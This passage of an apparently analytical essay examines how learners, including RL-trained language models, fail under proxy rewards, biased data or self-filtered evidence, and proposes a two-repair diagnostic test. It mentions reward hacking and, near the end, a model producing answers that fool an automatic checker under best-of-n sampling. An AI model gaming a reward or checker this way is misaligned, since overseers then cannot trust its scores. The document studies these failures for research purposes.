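| A bad answer gets more than the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
| A common bad answer gets more than average but less than the best one | Harmful, because it can stall learning |
| A mediocre answer gets too little | Beneficial if that answer starts out more likely than the best one |
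| An answer gets the wrong reward, but still less than the starting average | Benign, unless it is the best answer |
| A very unlikely answer gets the wrong reward | Benign |

Bad answers that receive middling rewards matter most for filtering. The proxy still ranks the best answer highest, so a learner that fully maximised the proxy would do what its designers want, but the learner may stall long before that point.

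Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that instruction, while the strict reward could teach both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only the half-point reward worked.

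The classification is less useful for predicting which reward model will train a language model best. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy score so that it ignored errors unlikely to do harm, then compared 13 reward models on four language models. The adjusted score usually predicted the language model's improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

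These stalls fit the working definition well, because an answer's current probability determines how much its reward can change the learner. But they may just reflect a poor learning rule. If each logit changed at the rate $r(y)-V$, without the factor $\pi(y)$, the best answer's logit would gain 0.2 per unit of time on the mediocre answer's. The best answer would become the more likely of the two after about 17 units, even though it started out 30 times less likely.

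### A test with two repairs

We suggest a test of our own that uses two copies of a learner that is ignoring useful evidence. One copy would get a corrected reward but keep its data stream, so it would still receive only the evidence that its earlier choices or filters let through. The other would get the missing data but keep its original reward. We would then check which change fixes the failure.

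Two further runs help to interpret the result. One applies both repairs to a third copy, and the other applies them to a new learner of the same design that has never trained on the faulty reward or data.

| Result | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Only the corrected reward works | Proxy failure |
| Only the restored data work | Selection bias or poor exploration |
| Either repair works alone | The failure needs both a bad reward and missing data |
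| The repairs work only together | Each fault is enough to cause the failure |
| Both repairs fail together, but the new learner succeeds | The old learner's state blocks the correction |
| The new learner fails too | The task is too hard or the learner is unsuitable |

If the news site were paid for catchiness and had no fact-checks, it would need both accuracy-based pay and fact-checks, since neither would help alone. These could be two ordinary faults that happen to coincide, or the bad reward could have led the site to stop checking facts.

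The best evidence that selective filtering is a distinct failure mode would be a case where the reward is correct and the information is available, but the learner's own state prevents it from using that information. An otherwise identical learner without the same history would be able to use it.

The experimenter has to hold the data stream fixed in this test, because a learner that gathers its own data will gather different data once its reward changes. Otherwise, the effects of the two repairs will be mixed together. The first copy must also get the true reward, not just one that works better, because Shang and colleagues' result shows that a wrong reward can end a stall.

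### What the existing experiments show

In the policing model, Ensign and colleagues corrected the records without changing how the system used them to assign patrols, and this stopped the runaway feedback in simulation. No one seems to have run the matching experiment, which would correct the objective and leave the records biased, but any target calculated from those records would probably inherit their bias.

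In the bee experiments on learning traps, the points were already correct, and showing people the outcomes for bees they avoided helped many of them learn the full rule. Reversing the payoffs also helped, but because it also changed what people saw, it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

In the self-locking case, AREW changed how training assigned credit, but the model then asked better questions, which gave it better data. Completing the test would require giving the model good questions and informative replies while keeping the plain outcome reward.

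To reduce visual shortcuts, Xu changed the reward but kept the same training questions. The correction was imperfect because the new penalty also applied to legitimate answers. A still-missing experiment would keep the ordinary reward and train on videos where reordering the frames changes the right answer.

Other experiments come closer to restoring only the data. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a bird classifier's last layer on balanced examples, and Qu gave a small model worked examples before training it by reinforcement learning with the same automatic check. Both changes greatly improved the results, which favours the view that missing data, or data in the wrong proportions, caused the failure.

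There is less evidence that a learner's history can block correction once the reward and the data are right. Xu's comparison of early and late penalties gives only weak support. The experiment on base-rate neglect may come closer to showing this, since people who started with less information ended with more accurate beliefs. The groups differed only in what they knew at the start, which resembles the comparison with a new learner. But Bordalo's explanation suggests that people can misunderstand a problem without filtering evidence about it.

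### Feedback that is wrong for some inputs

The two repairs are hard to separate when a single label is both the data and the reward. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies a learner that has to work out which of two actions people prefer, when the feedback is unreliable on a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs. There are two possible worlds, which differ only on these inputs. After $n$ questions, Gaikwad states that in at least one of the worlds, the learner's expected loss is at least

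$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the loss from acting as if in the wrong world, and $\kappa$ measures how much each relevant answer helps to tell the worlds apart. $\kappa$ depends on $\varepsilon$, how far the feedback differs from a coin flip. If 5% of inputs are affected and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\kappa$ is about 0.08. The minimum loss is then about 17% of $\gamma$ after 100 questions and 0.4% after 1,000. This bound shrinks quickly as the learner asks more questions, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

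Gaikwad also considers an oracle that identifies the affected inputs, so the learner can ask only about those. With the same numbers, about 115 answers would be enough to cut the expected loss to a tenth of $\gamma$, although the learner would have to look through about 2,300 inputs to find that many affected ones.

However, the set-up seems to contain an inconsistency. Feedback on the affected inputs favours the better action 60% of the time in one world and 40% of the time in the other, but the better action also switches between the two worlds. If A is better in the first world and B in the second, people choose A 60% of the time in both, so the learner can't tell from their answers which world it is in.

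If this reading is right, the formula understates the problem. No number of questions would reduce the loss, and an oracle that only identifies where the feedback is unreliable wouldn't help either. The learner would need to know that the feedback is reversed, or get evidence from another source. The working paper describes experiments but reports no results, so it doesn't resolve the issue. It also doesn't show selective filtering, since the bias doesn't depend on what the learner does.

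### What would follow in practice

If filtering is a distinct failure, correcting the reward and adding data won't always be enough, and engineers will need some evidence that the learner cannot screen out. They could have people review a random sample of what the system discards, though this works only if the reviewers can recognise which cases were discarded wrongly. If 5% of the discarded cases were mistakes, a random sample of 200 would contain about 10 of them, and the chance of it containing none is less than 1 in 10,000.

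Engineers would also want to test early in training whether changing the evidence changes the output, and to save copies of the model from before it comes to rely on a shortcut. If a late correction failed, they could apply it to an earlier copy or train a new model. This could be very expensive for a large model, which is a reason to run the comparison on small ones first.

If selective filtering is not a distinct failure mode, engineers can use existing remedies, but they have to choose the right one. A better reward won't help a lender that has no repayment records from a town. More exploration can do harm when the proxy is wrong, because it helps the learner find the proxy's mistakes. Suppose a model produces an answer that fools the checker once in 1,000 attempts. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of finding such an answer. With 1,000 attempts,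 the chance is 63%.
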